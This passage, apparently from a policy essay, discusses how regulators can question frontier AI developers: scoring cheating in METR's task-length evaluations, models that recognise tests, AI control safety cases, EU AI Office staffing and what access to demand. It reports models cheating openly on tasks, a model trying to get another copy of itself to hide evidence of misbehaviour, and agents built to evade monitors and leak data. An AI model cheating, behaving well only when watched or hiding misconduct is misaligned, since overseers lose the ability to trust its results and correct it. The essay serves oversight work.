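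A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the evaluator excludes those attempts.

Each method has some merit. A customer who wanted the work done properly would count cheating as a failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Finding a flaw in the test can also take considerable skill, which matters to a regulator worried about hacking. Leaving out the disputed attempts avoids the choice but discards evidence, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

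If a regulator asks how long a task the model can complete, the developer could therefore answer "about 11 hours" or "over 270 hours" and defend either figure. The regulator should ask for the result of every attempt and the rules for scoring it. It can then apply one method to all developers, so that none gains by choosing its own. METR also warns that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the regulator should ask for those too.

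The regulator can check the developer's labels by reading a random sample of transcripts. If it reads 60 attempts marked as honest successes and finds no cheating, up to about 5% of all attempts with that label could still involve cheating. The regulator can also rerun some tasks, but a model may respond differently to the same input. If a developer reports 60 successes in 100 attempts, a rerun could easily produce 50 or 70, so a small difference is not evidence that the developer's answer was false.

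Raw results can show how a developer got its figure, but the regulator can't use them to determine which method is right. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. All three are above 8 hours, so the regulator doesn't need to choose between them if its rules become stricter at that threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours, the regulator has to decide how to treat cheating before it can tell whether the model is above it.

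### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, even if nobody programmed it to. It might detect the test from signs such as an invented company name, unusually tidy files, or a password left where it is too easy to find.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that can recognise a test and has tried to hide misconduct has two of the abilities it would need to mislead an evaluator. Neither observation proves that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. It cheated openly and often in METR's tests, so recognising a test does not always lead a model to behave well.

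Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would break its instructions about 5 times in 1,000 tests, compared with 50 times in 1,000 ordinary tasks. The developer could hand over every test transcript and answer every question truthfully, and the regulator would still underestimate the failure rate tenfold.

Questioning helped to expose Volkswagen because some of its employees knew about the defeat device and one of them eventually admitted it. If a model learned during training to behave well in tests, there may be no employee who knows about it and could admit it. Better test results are also hard to interpret. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

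Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks in the developer's logs. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, or compare runs where its written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. A model could recognise a test without writing that down, so finding no difference between those runs is only weak reassurance. Evaluators who can alter the model's internal state, as the European Commission's rules allow, could try to suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes. This depends on finding the right part of the model, which nobody can yet do with certainty.

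A regulator can at least ask what the developer has tested. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest asking how internal models score in tests of whether they recognise evaluations, and whether the developer has tried, through prompts or further training, to get a model to fool its monitors consistently. A developer that has never tried this can say little about how its monitors would cope with a model that set out to fool them.

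### When the model changes before the review ends

Eleven weeks after sending its first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the replies. An NRC reactor review takes longer, at 18 months, but the reactor design stays much the same during the review. An AI developer can replace a model, connect it to new tools or weaken a safeguard in an afternoon. An answer about one version may also be wrong about another version in use at the same time. For example, the agent that entered the Medicare portal did not have the safeguards that a customer would have seen.

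Companies in court cases have faced similar questions about which version of a system to examine. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer may have updated or withdrawn a model before anyone can study the version that caused the harm. Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to keep a copy of each major version. These copies would be cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. By comparison, OpenAI is searching about 50,000 terabytes of logs. The developer would also have to keep the prompts, tools and monitoring software that went with the model, because the model might behave differently without them.

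Regulators can also ask the same questions regularly. In their disclosure proposal, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A regulator that took 11 weeks to read each report would finish just before the next one was due, or after it if the developer made a major update in the meantime. Two of the benchmarks that the proposal recommends may also soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the most capable models.

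A regulator could require the developer to report any change to the most important facts within days. For example, if a developer had stated that none of its agents could reach the internet without human approval, it would have to tell the regulator before giving an agent that ability. Similarly, a plant owner has to notify the NRC of significant safety information without waiting to be asked. The duty works only for changes that the developer decides on or notices.

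### Who can judge the answers

Developers employ most of the people who know how to train and test frontier models, and own most of the computers needed to do it. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure in July. In *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Dagens PS cited an estimate that about 35 people work on the most capable models, and said the job would probably need more than 150.

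Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have just under 80 people. According to Christoph, the policy organisation Pour Demain recommends about twice that many, 160, for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting, partly because EU salaries cannot match those of AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that two early hiring rounds produced 27 technology specialists. In a call for contract staff that closed in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) offered one-year contracts, extendable to a maximum of six years. Reviewers learn to recognise suspicious answers partly through experience, and the office will have to let these employees go after they have gained some of that experience.

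The 60 experts on the Commission's scientific panel can help, but most are academics and presumably have other work. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for two years and asked them to cover subjects from model classification to evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, Mätzler reports.

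These numbers are weak evidence of how well the office can judge any single answer. One METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks. A unit of 40 could do similar work on a few well-chosen questions, but not on every model from more than 30 companies. It may therefore learn more by examining a few answers in depth than by reading all of them quickly.

Computing power is a separate difficulty. OpenAI's log search costs more than $15 million a month, and a regulator could not afford to repeat it. The regulator could instead choose the searches and have the developer run them. A US copyright case shows what can go wrong when outsiders depend on a developer's computers. OpenAI gave the *New York Times* and other newspapers two virtual computers on which to search its training data for their articles. After the *Times* had spent over 150 hours on the work,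 the newspapers' programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system.

The two sides later agreed on a search for web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles. That search will miss paraphrases and some copies republished elsewhere. A regulator that relies on a developer's computers should keep its own copy of the results and choose the search terms itself. It also needs someone who understands what those terms will miss.

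### Safety cases

A regulator short of experts can make the developer do more of the explaining by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms and railways, among others, have long written them. The developer has to say exactly what it claims and which evidence supports each part, so reviewers can question the parts separately.

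Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Each argument calls for different questions. A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that they work, while one that relies on incapability has to defend its measurements of what the model can do, and would have trouble defending a result that ranges from 11 to 270 hours.

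Tomek Korbak and colleagues worked through an example of the safeguards argument in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025). An AI company uses an agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not leak sensitive information. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data, and measure how often the safeguards stop them. The conclusion depends on three claims, each of which a reviewer can question.

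| Claim in the safety case | A question that could expose a weakness |
|---|---|
| The testers got the model to try as hard and as skilfully as it could | What did each version attempt, and how much did results improve with more effort? |
| The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test | Which tools and permissions does the real agent have that the tested one lacked? |
| The company extrapolated cautiously from the test results | How would the estimate change if the model were twice as successful at evading detection? |

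A reviewer who only asked whether the agent was safe would probably get a description of the safeguards. A reviewer who has the safety case can ask for the evidence behind the claim that seems least certain.

But a persuasive argument can hide a weak premise. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three claims, and the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only 73% confident that all three are true, even though each step may seem to strengthen the case. If the agent recognised the test, the claim about real use may be false even if the other two are true.

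Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for premises in the safety case that might be false.

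An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a lack of known incidents as evidence of safety, as OpenAI might have done before it searched its logs. A regulator can ask the developer to include the best argument against its conclusion and to state what evidence would make it withdraw the safety case. It can also assign one reviewer to attack the case rather than assess it. METR did something close to this when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report but criticised some of the reasoning. The method still requires a reviewer who knows enough to recognise a weak premise, so safety cases can help a small number of experts review more but cannot replace them.

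### What a request should demand

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents in court lack. The same list can help a regulator decide what to request.

| What the developer has | What a regulator could demand |
|---|---|
| Model | Access to the exact version in question, with and without its usual safeguards |
| Data | Searches of the training data for items that the regulator chooses |
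| Documentation | Dated design decisions, test plans and objections from staff |
| Logs | Records of what agents did, and the results of specified searches |
| Expertise | Explanations from the engineers who did the work, under their own names |
| Computing power | Enough capacity to finish the regulator's tests in a reasonable time |
| Infrastructure | The software that runs the agents, tests and monitors, with instructions |

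Debates about access often focus on the model and its data, but Cen and colleagues argue that expertise, computing power and infrastructure also matter. A regulator might receive a model's weights and be unable to run them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a setup guide for outside assessors, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and access to a version without the usual safeguards.

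A developer may refuse to provide one item because it would reveal a trade secret, and offer another instead. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a regulator that wants to know whether a model's training data included a particular book may learn as much from a supervised search of the data as from a copy of it.

Documents are sometimes a poor substitute for the system itself. Defendants in the United States have sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, but courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of 24 disputed proceedings. In one refusal, a California court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method. A New Jersey court took the opposite view after hearing about FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had found that the program excluded some DNA data, which its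 documentation did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors got the code only because another court had ordered its disclosure.

In a court case, a private claimant usually has to justify each demand for evidence before seeing any of it, whereas the European Commission can demand whatever it needs to assess compliance. But the Commission still has to know which of the seven items would answer its question, and a developer may supply a large amount of documentation when a short test would be more informative.

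### Which questions anyone can settle

Different statements about a developer's training data require different evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell from a model's responses whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer truthfully reported what it paid the workers who labelled the data. A regulator could check these claims against contracts, consent records and payments. To find out whether the data included a particular document, the regulator would need a way to search the data. It is much harder to confirm that the developer has disclosed all the data it used, because a reviewer would need to know what to look for.

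The questions that regulators and evaluators put to developers can be sorted in a similar way.

| Question to the developer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| **Documents can settle it** | |
| When did you learn of this incident? | Dated messages and incident records |
| Which uses of your internal models do you prohibit? | Staff policies |
| What share of changes to your training software does a human expert review? | Review records |
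| Did you have a licence for this dataset? | The contract |
| **It needs access** | |
| Does the model perform as you reported? | Raw results and a rerun of some tests |
| Did the training data include this book? | A search of the data |
| How many times have your agents entered outside systems without permission? | A log search with a known detection rate |
| Would your monitors catch an agent that tried to evade them? | Testing by outsiders who try to get past them |
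| **No one can yet answer it reliably** | |
| Would the model behave the same way if it were sure that nobody was watching? | No accepted test |
| What is the most the model could do if somebody found the best way to use it? | Tests give only a minimum |
| Has it learned to hide bad behaviour, or stopped behaving badly? | Test results can look the same in both cases |

Documents can settle a question only if they are genuine and complete. OpenAI's internal records could show when its security team recorded the Medicare incident, but an employee might have noticed it earlier and told nobody. A written policy shows what a company prohibits, so a regulator that wants to know what staff do has to check permissions and logs.

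Giving outside experts access to a developer's systems usually produces an estimate rather than a yes or no. Testers who fail to get past a monitor in three weeks may have lacked time or skill, and a log search will miss some incidents. The regulator should ask how many attempts the testers made and how often they succeeded, because a developer can truthfully say "we tested our monitors" even if the testers got past them every time.

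If nobody can answer a question, repeating it will at best get the developer to admit that it doesn't know. If the developer answers confidently, the regulator should ask what it measured. The regulator can then ask what the developer has done to limit the damage if the worst answer is true. For example, can an agent reach the internet without approval, who would notice if it did, and how quickly could they stop it? The regulator can settle those questions with documents and tests, even if nobody knows what the agent would do when it finds no sign of being monitored.
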